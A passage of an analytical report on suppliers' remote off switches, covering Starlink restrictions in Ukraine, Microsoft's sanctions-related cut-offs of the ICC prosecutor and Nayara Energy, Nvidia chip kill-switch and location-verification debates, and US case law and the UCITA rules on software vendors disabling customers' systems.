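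On October 24 Musk confirmed part of this, saying that SpaceX had closed a "loophole" in the commercial Starlink service because Ukraine had used it for offensive drone strikes, in breach of terms that allow only "civilian or defensive use". He still said that the government was responsible for any change to Starshield. Ukrainian officials denied breaking the terms, according to the Associated Press' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026).

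Musk's explanation doesn't fit the published terms very well. According to the terms quoted in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026), Starlink is "not designed or intended" for use with "offensive or defensive weaponry". That wording reads more like a manufacturer's warning than a ban, and it treats defensive and offensive weapons alike. SpaceX had also known about the drones since at least 2023. A vendor may start enforcing a rule it has long ignored, but doing so overnight, without notice, against an army at war is reckless even if the rule is clear. The speed limit couldn't separate defensive from offensive use anyway, because a drone chasing a Russian Shahed attack drone flies at least as fast as one on its way to bomb a depot.

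President Volodymyr Zelensky announced the same day that speeds were back to normal. By November 12 he said the restrictions had returned (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*, 2026). A limit of 100 mph (about 160 km/h) kept interceptors from catching Russia's jet-powered drones, according to Bellini (*Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*, 2026). In early December Kyiv said that SpaceX had cited a technical issue, and Musk maintained that he had restricted only Starlink (Vivdych, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, 2026).

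### Moving the switch to the government

Governments have tried to keep Musk from making such decisions by buying the service themselves. The Pentagon agreed in June 2023 to buy Starlink service for Ukraine. Buying the service doesn't necessarily give a government control over it, though, and Harvard's Belfer Center noted that nobody had disclosed the details of an earlier agreement between the US government and SpaceX. Starshield was a further step toward government control. A congressional aide told the Associated Press that it was created partly because of worries about Musk's control of Starlink.

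Ukraine got access to Starshield in December 2024. Ukraine's contract is with the US government and expires in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026)), and Germany reportedly pays for it. Ukraine therefore depends on a vendor, a foreign government that holds the contract and another that funds it. PBS reported that Zelensky gave Musk a state honour and asked him to extend coverage over Russia. Zelensky also sought Trump's approval for this (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*).

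The arrangement has made it harder to find out who is responsible. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the October slowdown, and the office replied that the department should deal with it. Two Democratic senators then gave Musk until November 30 to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records (YAC News, *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records*, 2026). On December 2, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Starshield was not yet operational in Ukraine because the contracts were unfinished, according to Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with two years of reports that Ukraine was using Starshield, unless he meant a new arrangement.

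*Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) describes armed forces rushing to find alternatives. After the October slowdown, the Finnish satellite company Iceye said it would explore "sovereign satellite communications" with Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry. Such a network would take years to build, since SpaceX operates about two-thirds of all active satellites. A Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi that it had always expected this day to come and that some of its systems could work without Starlink.

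### The case for and against a supplier's veto

The Daily Asian Age quotes Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, as objecting that Musk alone controls Starlink, so people's access to an essential service depends on "his whims". If the Kherson account is right, Musk changed the course of a battle because of his own estimate of what Russia would do. Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon for an explanation got very little. The Pentagon feared this kind of veto from Anthropic, which, unlike SpaceX, had no switch to shut off its service.

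Space4Peace's *Elon Musk biographer admits suggestion SpaceX head blocked Ukraine drone attack* quotes Musk's defence that turning on coverage for the Crimea attack would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". This defence deserves more respect than it usually gets, because a private company has no general duty to join an attack, and some senior US officials also thought in 2022 that Russia might carry out its nuclear threats. Ukraine later retook Kherson and struck the Russian navy without a nuclear response, which counts against the fear of escalation but doesn't show that it was foolish at the time.

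SpaceX's conduct is much easier to defend near Crimea than around Kherson. Near Crimea, it declined to extend its service for a new operation. Around Kherson, it reportedly cut off service that soldiers were already using to aim their guns and find the enemy, on land that Russia had seized from Ukraine months earlier. People may have died because of the cutoff, regardless of how the battle ended. A supplier that objects to a kind of operation can say so before an army plans one, and can tell the army privately where coverage ends so that the enemy doesn't find out.

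Giving the decision to an elected government answers part of Lane Fox's objection, but mainly for that government's own citizens. Ukrainians can't vote in American elections, and in October 2026 the US government was in a dispute with Kyiv over Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries. Starlink wasn't helping with those attacks, because it doesn't work over Russian territory. If the White House did order the slowdown to stop them, it put pressure on Ukraine by weakening the defence of its cities.

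## Foreign buyers and sellers' off switches: the International Criminal Court, Nayara Energy and Nvidia

Others had worried about a foreign company's off switch before Ukraine's allies did. In 2025 the International Criminal Court in The Hague and Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, both had trouble with their Microsoft services because of sanctions, though nobody had accused either of breaking a usage policy. That summer China's internet regulator accused Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, of building a remote kill switch into a chip made for Chinese buyers. Nvidia denied it. At the time, members of the US Congress were proposing that such chips should at least report their location.

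### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and similar offences. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded by sanctioning the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on February 6, 2025. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the person named.

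Microsoft cancelled Khan's email address and he moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, according to court staff cited in an Associated Press report, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025). Banks in Britain also blocked his accounts.

Microsoft disputes the common version, that it cut off the court. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, but acknowledged having been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Both versions could be true, since a supplier can keep serving an organisation while one person there loses an account. But Microsoft's wording left open who had closed the account, and heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* described the question as still in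 dispute after Brad Smith repeated the denial in June.

Microsoft executive Hugh Milward was more definite in February 2026, when he told British MPs that ending Khan's access was "the ICC's decision", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When an MP objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions, Milward replied "We did", then added that the court can switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in this evidence and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company returned to its 2025 wording but still maintained that the court made the decisions about user access, so it is unclear exactly what it was retracting.

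It may not matter much who closed the account. If the court closed it, the most likely reason is that keeping Khan connected would have put Microsoft in breach of US law and endangered the service for everyone else. The US government would then have got a court in the Netherlands to disconnect its own prosecutor, and Microsoft could truthfully say that it had not suspended anything.

*Life under sanctions*, an article on the news site JusticeInfo, describes US measures against four of the court's judges that followed the sanctions on Khan. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from ZenDiS, a company owned by the German government. An organisation can run openDesk on its own machines, so no foreign supplier can close its accounts. The change doesn't help with blocked bank accounts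 or replace any other American technology the court uses.

### Nayara Energy

Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy is less ambiguous. Nayara runs India's second-largest single-site refinery, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns a large part of it. On July 18, 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara in a round of measures against Russia. Microsoft then stopped serving the company, which disrupted employees' Outlook email and Teams, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for temporary email.

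Nayara also sued in the Delhi High Court. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported Nayara's complaint that Microsoft was withholding the refiner's own data, as well as software it had bought under "fully paid-up licences". The complaint about data is more serious because a company can replace an email service in a few days, as Nayara did, but it can't buy its old correspondence from another supplier.

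Nayara's legal argument was that an American company had applied European rules to an Indian customer, although neither Indian nor US law required it to. Nayara called this a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and a "dangerous precedent for corporate overreach", according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). But Microsoft had a reason to be careful, because it has a large business in Europe. If a regulator there decided that it had served a sanctioned company, the fines could far exceed what Nayara paid for its licences.

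Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued notice to Microsoft on July 28. Two days later, just before the next hearing, Microsoft restored all services (Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025)). Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, and WorldECR repeated this in its headline, *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). However, Thyagarajan reported for the legal news site Bar and Bench, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, that Nayara had withdrawn its petition. A withdrawal would be expected once the court had nothing left to order, and it means the court probably never decided whether Microsoft could apply EU sanctions in India.

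The sanctions were still in force when Microsoft reversed the cut-off, so they can't have clearly required it, unless Microsoft found some arrangement that satisfied them. It seems more likely that its lawyers first read them cautiously and then found that this also carried risks. Nayara had sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which has staff and assets under the court's jurisdiction. Khan had no comparable remedy, because a Dutch judge could not have released Microsoft from an American sanctions order.

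The lost email was a small part of Nayara's trouble. The refinery had to scale back because it was running out of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). A court in Delhi could fix the software problem in a week, but not the storage and shipping problems.

### European measures against dependence

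Many Europeans reacted to the Khan affair as though Microsoft had cut off the court itself. heise online's *Criminal Court* quoted critics who said "We urgently need alternatives". In Britain, a member of Parliament asked how the government would stop foreign companies from unexpectedly withdrawing software from public bodies. In its reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), the government cited Microsoft's strong denial. That was a weak answer, because the question would matter just as much if the denial were true.

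By February 2026 British MPs were harder to reassure. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, told Milward that the White House preferred tariffs for now but might one day suspend cloud services. Milward said that Microsoft "would not have a business for very long" if it willingly cut off customers. That is surely correct, but the MPs were asking about a cut-off that the White House might force on Microsoft.

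He also offered some specific protections. Customers can add their own encryption, which keeps a foreign government from reading their data but doesn't keep the service running. A product called Azure Local can run disconnected from Microsoft's cloud, but only for certain kinds of work and for a limited time, which could let a ministry move elsewhere. Microsoft has also promised in its contracts to defend government customers in US courts. That may defeat an unlawful order, but sanctions are usually legal in the US, and a ministry can't go without email for the year a court case might take.

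The EU's main law on changing suppliers, the Data Act, has applied since September 12, 2025. A cloud company may not demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, keep the service running in the meantime, and give the customer at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. If the move is technically impossible in that time, the company can take up to seven months. From January 12, 2027, cloud companies may no longer charge for switching.

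These rules are written for customers that decide to leave, but sanctions can take effect overnight, so the rules would have done little for Khan in February 2025. They help before any sanctions are imposed, by making it cheaper to keep a second supplier or to leave while relations are still good.

In October 2025 the European Commission went further for its own purchases with its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, written for a tender worth up to €180 million. The framework grades a cloud service against eight objectives, including whose laws the supplier must obey, who can operate the service and where its components come from. A bid that falls below the minimum level on any objective fails. An American company that puts its data centre in Frankfurt and hires only Europeans will still score badly on whose laws it must obey. In January 2026 the French government announced that its departments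 would replace Teams and Zoom by 2027 with Visio, a video-call service that the state developed itself.

Europe's position is a little awkward, because EU sanctions led Microsoft to cut off Nayara. An Indian official who read the Commission's framework could reasonably apply the same test to suppliers with large European businesses.

### China's accusation and Nvidia's answer

Chips are harder for a foreign government to switch off than email accounts, because the buyer has them in its own building. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia and demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese data centres, to stay within US export controls. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, the regulator believed someone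 could use the backdoor to disable the chips remotely.

The accusation may well be wrong about the H20. Nvidia would have risked most of its foreign business for a feature it had no commercial use for, and China has an interest in steering buyers towards its own chip makers. But the suspicion had some basis, because in May American lawmakers had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to include a way to check whether they had been diverted.

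Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered both governments in one blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He told China that the chips contained no kill switch and told Washington not to ask for one (Brodkin, 2025, *Nvidia warns of "disaster" if it has to put kill switch*, Ars Technica). Reber argues that a hacker who stole the key could use the same switch as the chip's maker. Nvidia's processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so he says a stolen key could do enormous damage, and nobody could remove the flaw with an update because it would be in the hardware.

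Reber's precedent was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a second set of keys that let the government read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence reduced trust in the wider system. Reber also rejected the comparison with a phone that its owner can wipe after a theft, because the owner controls that function. He likened a chip that has a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

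The argument is strong against a secret switch built into every chip but weaker against a check that only reports a chip's location. Someone who stole the key to a location check could lie about where a chip is but couldn't turn off a CT scanner. Reber says little in the post about location checks, which were mostly what Congress was considering.

Like Anthropic with Claude Gov, Nvidia had to convince a suspicious customer that it had no hidden switch. A Chinese data centre could protect itself from a remote command by keeping its H20s off the internet, but that would make the chips much less useful if it rented them out.

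### How far away a chip can be

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random question, the chip signs an answer with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures the time until the answer arrives. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

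An answer after 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km. The true distance is nearly always shorter, because cables don't run straight and routers and the chip take time to respond. Every millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the estimate.

Suppose a company has told the US government that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. A chip there could answer the server in as little as 3 ms. If the answer takes 8 ms, the chip is within 800 km of Singapore. The Chinese island province of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, and an answer from there would take about 20 ms, so the chip is not in China.

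A quick answer proves that the chip is near, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow one proves very little, because someone can delay it. An answer after 25 ms could come from a chip in Hainan, or from one in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. The server can repeat the question and keep the fastest time, which removes most temporary delays. Several servers in different cities can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within range of all of them.

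It works much less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need an answer in under 1.4 ms to rule out a chip on the other side. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says such places need unusual accuracy. Signals travel at 200 km per millisecond in fibre but about 300 km per millisecond by radio, so somebody with a very good microwave link could answer within 10 ms from up to 1,500 km away. A regulator that expected determined cheating would have to base its limits on the radio speed.

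Cost is not the obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that researchers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip. The paper proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, request checks from time to time.

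Keeping the key secure is a bigger problem. Anyone who extracted it from a chip could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore and ship the chip to Shenzhen, and the computer would answer on time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that H100s seem to have protection against reverting to older, weaker internal software, but that this protection is probably not secure enough and new chips could be necessary.

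### What the location leaves out

A location check can't show what a chip is being used for or who is using it. For a chip in Kuala Lumpur, the check returns the same result whether the chip is forecasting the weather or sorting intercepted phone calls. A Chinese laboratory can rent that chip over the internet without smuggling anything, and every check will confirm that the chip is where the seller left it. The US Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access, and Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that it was applying them worldwide. Those rules depend on the cloud company knowing its customers, and Anthropic's experience with Chinese-owned firms suggests that a customer can easily hide behind someone else's name.

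A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected. The regulator then knows that the chip has stopped reporting, which is useful if a whole shipment does so, but the chip keeps working.

For that reason, some researchers want chips that can act on the answer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a chip that determines its location and restricts its operation in a forbidden country. FlexHEG, a more ambitious design, adds a tamper-resistant processor that could enforce a range of rules from inside the machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a strong enough version would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could set limits remotely and rely on the chip to enforce them anywhere.

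Reber's objections apply in full here, since a foreign buyer would have every reason to call this a kill switch. Mistakes would also do far more harm. If a check gave the wrong location for one chip in a thousand and only sent a report, a company with 100,000 chips would have to explain about 100 reports. If the chips stopped by themselves, about 100 would shut down, perhaps while in use. Even a processor that measured the size and pattern of a computation would reveal less about the computation's purpose than the prompts do.

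### The Chip Security Act

The bill before Congress is milder than this. It would require a "chip security mechanism", a broad term, on exported AI chips. A July 2025 draft in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let the Commerce Department choose among several options, none of which disables the chips. They include on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and timed checks of the kind just described.

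Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March 2026 version of the bill, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits are only "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can bring the chips back for the inspection, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive with little warning. The objection is sound, but the bill leaves the department free to order surprise visits.

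The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would allow more exports. Without them, it says, the government has to choose between refusing sales to whole regions and accepting that many chips will end up in China. A data centre operator in Malaysia might well prefer a chip that reports its location to no chip. The operator's choice between that chip and a Chinese one that reports nothing to Washington depends on how far behind the Chinese chip is.

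The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has since said that people at Nvidia told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but Foster's account is consistent with the existing prototype and with what Nvidia was already selling.

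The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. The vote was 42 to 0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, which reproduces the official record, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. In July senators prepared to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Tech*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

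On December 3 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described this as the last approval the plan needed. Congress had yet to release the final text or vote on it. One of the companion bills would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. That ban would rely on companies obeying the law and customs officers catching those that don't, with no need for tracking or an off switch.

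### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia has meanwhile built a tracking system that it can defend to both governments. In December 2025 it announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that reports on the condition of a customer's chips and can show where they are. The software was optional at first. The customer installs it, and Nvidia publishes the source code so that anyone can check what it collects. It can read data from the machine but can't change anything, so, as TechSpot pointed out, Nvidia could notice a chip in a forbidden country but would have no technical means of turning it off.

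On November 30, 2026, three days before Scott's announcement, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips. Smugglers won't voluntarily install a program that reveals their smuggling, but once installation is a condition of sale, a customer whose chips never report will look suspicious. Nvidia also visits customers to check that the chips are still there, and it can refuse to sell more to a customer whose chips are missing.

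## Business software switched off by its supplier

Software companies switched off their customers' products long before anyone proposed doing the same to chips. Enforcing a contract this way, without first going to court, is called technical self-help, or electronic self-help in older legal texts. American courts have dealt with it since the 1980s, mostly in disputes over unpaid bills.

### Revlon's warehouses

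The best-known case, between the software supplier Logisticon and the cosmetics company Revlon, never reached a ruling. Logisticon had agreed to build an inventory system for Revlon's warehouses in stages, with a payment after each. It could dial into Revlon's computers by modem to develop and test the software. Revlon disliked the first stage, and after Logisticon had tried to fix it, Revlon said it would withhold part of the first payment and cancel the rest of the contract. According to Gitter (1993), in *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*, Logisticon then dialled in, disabled the software, and told Revlon that it would restore the system once Revlon paid and that none of Revlon's data was affected.

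Revlon's two main distribution centres closed for three days, which delayed about $20 million of deliveries. In October 1990 Revlon sued in California for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets. The New York Times reported that Revlon had accused its supplier of "sabotaging" the software. The companies settled on undisclosed terms.

The pressure on Revlon came from its dependence on the software and had little to do with how much it owed. The two companies also disagreed about whether the software worked, and Logisticon decided that question for itself. According to Gitter, software disputes are usually of this kind, since customers seldom refuse to pay for a program they agree works.

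Logisticon called its action repossession. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business transactions that American states have widely adopted, a lender whose borrower defaults may take back the collateral without a court order, or make it unusable where it stands, if there is no "breach of the peace". That phrase mainly rules out violence and threats. Courts have tolerated a good deal of trickery, and in one nineteenth-century case they let creditors keep a piano they had collected by posing as piano tuners. Gitter points out that a vendor who gets access to a computer for testing, and then uses it to disable the software, could also argue that such trickery does not breach the peace. Disabling software over a modem is unlikely to lead to violence, so this limit restrains a software vendor very little.

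Switching off a company's software can cause a larger loss than repossessing a family's piano. Revlon couldn't ship its products after its supplier switched off its software, whereas a family without its piano can still go to work. Under traditional repossession law, a debtor can't recover damages for business lost because of a lawful repossession, on the theory that the debtor caused the loss by not paying.

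### Consent, warning and hidden code

In *American Computer v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.* (1991), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled for the vendor. Farrell, a farm equipment dealer, licensed software from Automatic Data Processing (ADP) under a contract that let ADP cancel the licence if Farrell defaulted. Farrell fell well behind on its payments. On June 30, 1987, ADP warned that it would end its services on July 8 unless Farrell paid, and on July 8 it deactivated the software. Farrell then paid what it owed, and ADP promptly turned the software back on.

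The case began when the company that leased computer hardware to Farrell and another dealer sued them for missed payments. The dealers filed counterclaims against ADP and others under many different laws. The court held that ADP had not committed extortion, because it was only exercising its rights under the contract. It also held that ADP's access to the dealers' computers was not unlawful, because they had agreed to it. Their trespass claim failed because the Minnesota statute they relied on protected only timber, hay and other products of the soil.

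The dealers also complained that the system had never worked properly, and the court let them pursue claims against ADP for breach of contract and breach of express warranties. ADP could therefore lawfully switch off the software before anyone had decided whether it had met its own obligations.

ADP said that after the software came back on, Farrell disconnected its modem, stopped paying and kept using the system. If so, ADP could no longer shut the software off remotely, even though it had won the legal right to do so.

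The vendor in *Clayton X-Ray v. Professional Systems* (1991), a Missouri Court of Appeals decision, did much worse. Clayton, which sold X-ray machines and film, had bought a computer system for $42,800 and never paid the last $10,000. Clayton had reasons to be unhappy, since an employee of Professional Systems had spent 1,100 hours trying to fix the software and the vendor later had to correct another 119 bugs. In 1986 the president of Professional Systems sent an employee to Clayton's office with a disk and told him to say it contained program changes. The disk contained a program that locked the system on October 31 and displayed a message to call about the bill.

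Professional Systems locked Clayton's system to collect an unpaid $10,000, and Clayton could no longer open its own business records. Clayton got them back fairly quickly, but only because it found a former employee of the vendor who knew how to undo the lock. A jury awarded Clayton $1,050 in actual damages and $10,000 in punitive damages for the lockout. The appeals court upheld both awards, saying the vendor had no legal right to lock the system, "or any colorable legal right". Professional Systems won the $10,000 it was owed, but the damages for the lockout were $1,050 more than that, and the jury also awarded $60,000 for faulty software.

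Gitter lists an earlier case, *Franks & Sons v. Information Solutions* (1988), in which a federal court in Oklahoma issued an injunction against a vendor that had installed a "drop-dead device" without telling its customer.

| Case | How the vendor disabled the software | What the customer knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Franks* (1988) | A built-in drop-dead device | Nothing about the device | Injunction against the vendor |
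| *Revlon* (1990) | Modem access meant for development | That the vendor could dial in | Settled |
| *Farrell* (1991) | Agreed remote access | The cancellation clause and the shut-off date | Lawful |
| *Clayton* (1991) | A program on a disk | Only a false story about program changes | Punitive damages |

Farrell and Clayton both owed money, so the debt doesn't explain why ADP won and Professional Systems lost. ADP had a cancellation clause and gave eight days' warning, while Professional Systems lied. Ownership probably mattered too, since ADP only licensed its software and kept full ownership, while Clayton had bought its system outright.

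These are only four cases, and just two of them led to a full judgment on who was in the right. They still fit the distinction between Anthropic's openly declared refusals and the secret changes that the Department of War said it feared. A customer that knows its supplier can switch off the software can refuse the contract, keep a second system ready or, like Farrell, unplug the line.

### What section 816 required

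In the 1990s the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, tried to write general rules for software contracts. The result was the *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (UCITA). From early on, the drafters fought over whether to allow self-help, such as a vendor disabling a customer's software. *Copyright and the Jurisprudence of Self-Help* (Cohen 1998) reports that one version would have let a vendor disable business software after ten business days' notice, and that for a while the draft contained two rival sections, one allowing the practice and one mostly forbidding it.

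The compromise was section 816, which the UCITA Standby Committee's *Agenda* (2001) sets out in full. It applied when a vendor cancelled a licence because the customer had broken it, and it imposed these conditions:

- The customer had to agree to self-help separately. Clicking "I agree" on the whole licence was not enough.
- The vendor had to give 15 days' notice to a person the customer had named, describing the alleged breach and saying whom to contact about it.
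- The vendor could not go ahead if it had reason to know that the shutdown would cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest affecting people outside the dispute.
- A court had to consider promptly any request to stop the shutdown.
- The customer could not sign these protections away before a breach, though the two sides could agree on stricter ones or rule out self-help entirely.

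Wrongful use made the vendor liable for the customer's direct losses. The vendor could also be liable for consequential losses, such as lost sales, even if the licence excluded them. This applied if the vendor did not give the notice, if it had reason to know of the danger to the public, or if the customer had described in good faith, within the 15 days, the losses a shutdown would cause.

Under these rules, Logisticon could not have disabled Revlon's software without a separate clause on self-help. With such a clause, Revlon would have had 15 days to ask a judge for help, find a stopgap, or write back that closing two distribution centres would hold up $20 million of goods. Disabling the software after such a letter would have exposed Logisticon to liability for the whole sum if it was wrong about the breach. If it was right and had followed the procedure, Revlon would have had to bear the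 loss.

A separate section, 605, covered limits that work automatically. A program licensed for 50 users at once could block a fifty-first without a special clause or warning. By 2001 the text required a vendor who took active steps to shut a customer down over a breach to follow section 816 instead. Section 605 also did not authorize the vendor to keep customers from their own data, at least where customers could reach it without the vendor's software.

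The difference carries over to AI fairly well. A classifier that blocks a forbidden request resembles the limit on the fifty-first user, since it stops one use and leaves the rest of the service running. Closing the account is self-help. An automatic limit is easier to justify because a mistake does less damage, but it still depends on software detecting the breach, and surveillance is much harder to detect than an extra user.

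### Vendors and business customers

The vendors' main argument was that a small developer with an unpaid bill might not be able to afford to sue a large company, and couldn't simply take the software back because the customer could keep a copy and go on using it. Creditors also argue more generally that cheap enforcement keeps prices down. The UCITA Standby Committee maintained that section 816 created no right to disable software, and that it protected customers better than existing law, under which a lender or lessor could disable goods without notice. The committee also warned that a complete ban might hurt small developers and conflict with federal copyright law, which protects owners who use technical locks.

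Gitter thought self-help was wrong in most software disputes, but could justify it where the customer was the more powerful side and could afford endless litigation. Even then, he expected it to backfire, because other customers would hear of it and take their business elsewhere. Both the exception and the warning apply to the powerful customers this report covers. An AI company that shut off an army or a major bank might be in the right and still frighten its other large customers.

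Business customers answered that the threat alone gave the vendor too much power. In *Protecting Your Corporate Client Against the Pitfalls of UCITA*, written for companies' in-house lawyers, McDonald (2000) argued that a company facing the loss of a system it can't run without may pay money it doesn't owe or give up rights it has. She also rejected the comparison with repossessing a car, because anyone can check whether a driver has missed a payment, while software disputes are often about whether the contract allows a particular use.

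Some of her objections were practical:

- Code that lets a vendor disable software is a hole in the customer's security. The vendor could trigger it by accident, and a disgruntled former employee or a hacker could trigger it on purpose.
- The 15 days could start with an email to someone on holiday. Even if somebody read it at once, the company would have to find the right lawyer, hire a local firm and get a hearing before the time ran out.
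- A right to damages is worth little against a small vendor with no assets.
- The official comment on section 816 said that a customer who fixed the breach could no longer lose the software, but the section itself did not. Customers' representatives had asked the drafters to add such a rule, and the drafters declined.

Nvidia's security chief made the first objection again 25 years later, about chips. The last objection is to what seems the least defensible part of the Act. If a shutdown is meant to make a customer comply, it makes no sense to allow one after the customer has complied.

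McDonald's preferred clause would forbid any electronic interference without a court order. For vendors who said they couldn't afford to go to court, she suggested a compromise in which the customer pays the vendor's legal fees if the vendor wins. This answers the cost argument, and a vendor that still insisted on an off switch would have to admit that it wanted the leverage. But the vendor would still have to wait for a court order, even if the customer's forbidden use was hurting somebody.

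### Cohen's critique

Julie Cohen, a law professor, objected to the whole approach while UCITA was still a draft. She argued that repossession law developed around people physically collecting objects, and that it let a creditor enter private property only if the owner consented or at least acquiesced. Courts had never needed to decide whether the rule against breaching the peace protected people from intrusion as well as violence. The draft extended that law to vendors remotely accessing computers in homes and offices, which Cohen called an unprecedented degree of intrusion.

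Cohen also thought that vendors would use their switches to enforce terms that the law might not uphold. For example, copyright law lets readers quote a work to criticise it, but a licence could define quotation as a breach, and software could then prevent it without a judge ever considering whether the term was valid. She wanted the law to give customers their own right of self-help, so that they could bypass a technical lock when necessary to preserve uses that copyright law permits.

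Cohen's most useful point for AI is narrower and agrees with McDonald's. She wrote that it is fairly easy to decide whether a customer has paid, but that other kinds of breach can raise difficult questions of fact or law. ADP needed only its own accounts to know that Farrell was behind. A vendor that suspects an intelligence agency of mass surveillance has to know who the targets are and what the law allows, and neither the *Farrell* nor the *Clayton* court had to decide such questions. The cases support disabling software over an unpaid bill after a fair warning, but they give much weaker support to a vendor acting on its own reading of a usage policy.

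### How the states responded

The Act had powerful opponents before any state voted on it. The American Law Institute, a body of senior lawyers and scholars that had co-sponsored the project, withdrew in early 1999. The commissioners went ahead alone that summer, although their president conceded that the text was flawed and proposed a "field test" in the state legislatures. Braucher (2000) reported in *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)* that 24 state attorneys general had objected or raised serious concerns on behalf of consumers.

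Maryland's version of UCITA took effect in October 2000, and Virginia's was due to follow in July 2001. No other state ever adopted the Act. Iowa passed a "bomb shelter" law, under which its courts would ignore a contract clause that chose UCITA as the governing law. A software company therefore couldn't rely on the Act against a customer in an Iowa court by writing "Maryland law applies" in a licence. North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont later passed similar laws.

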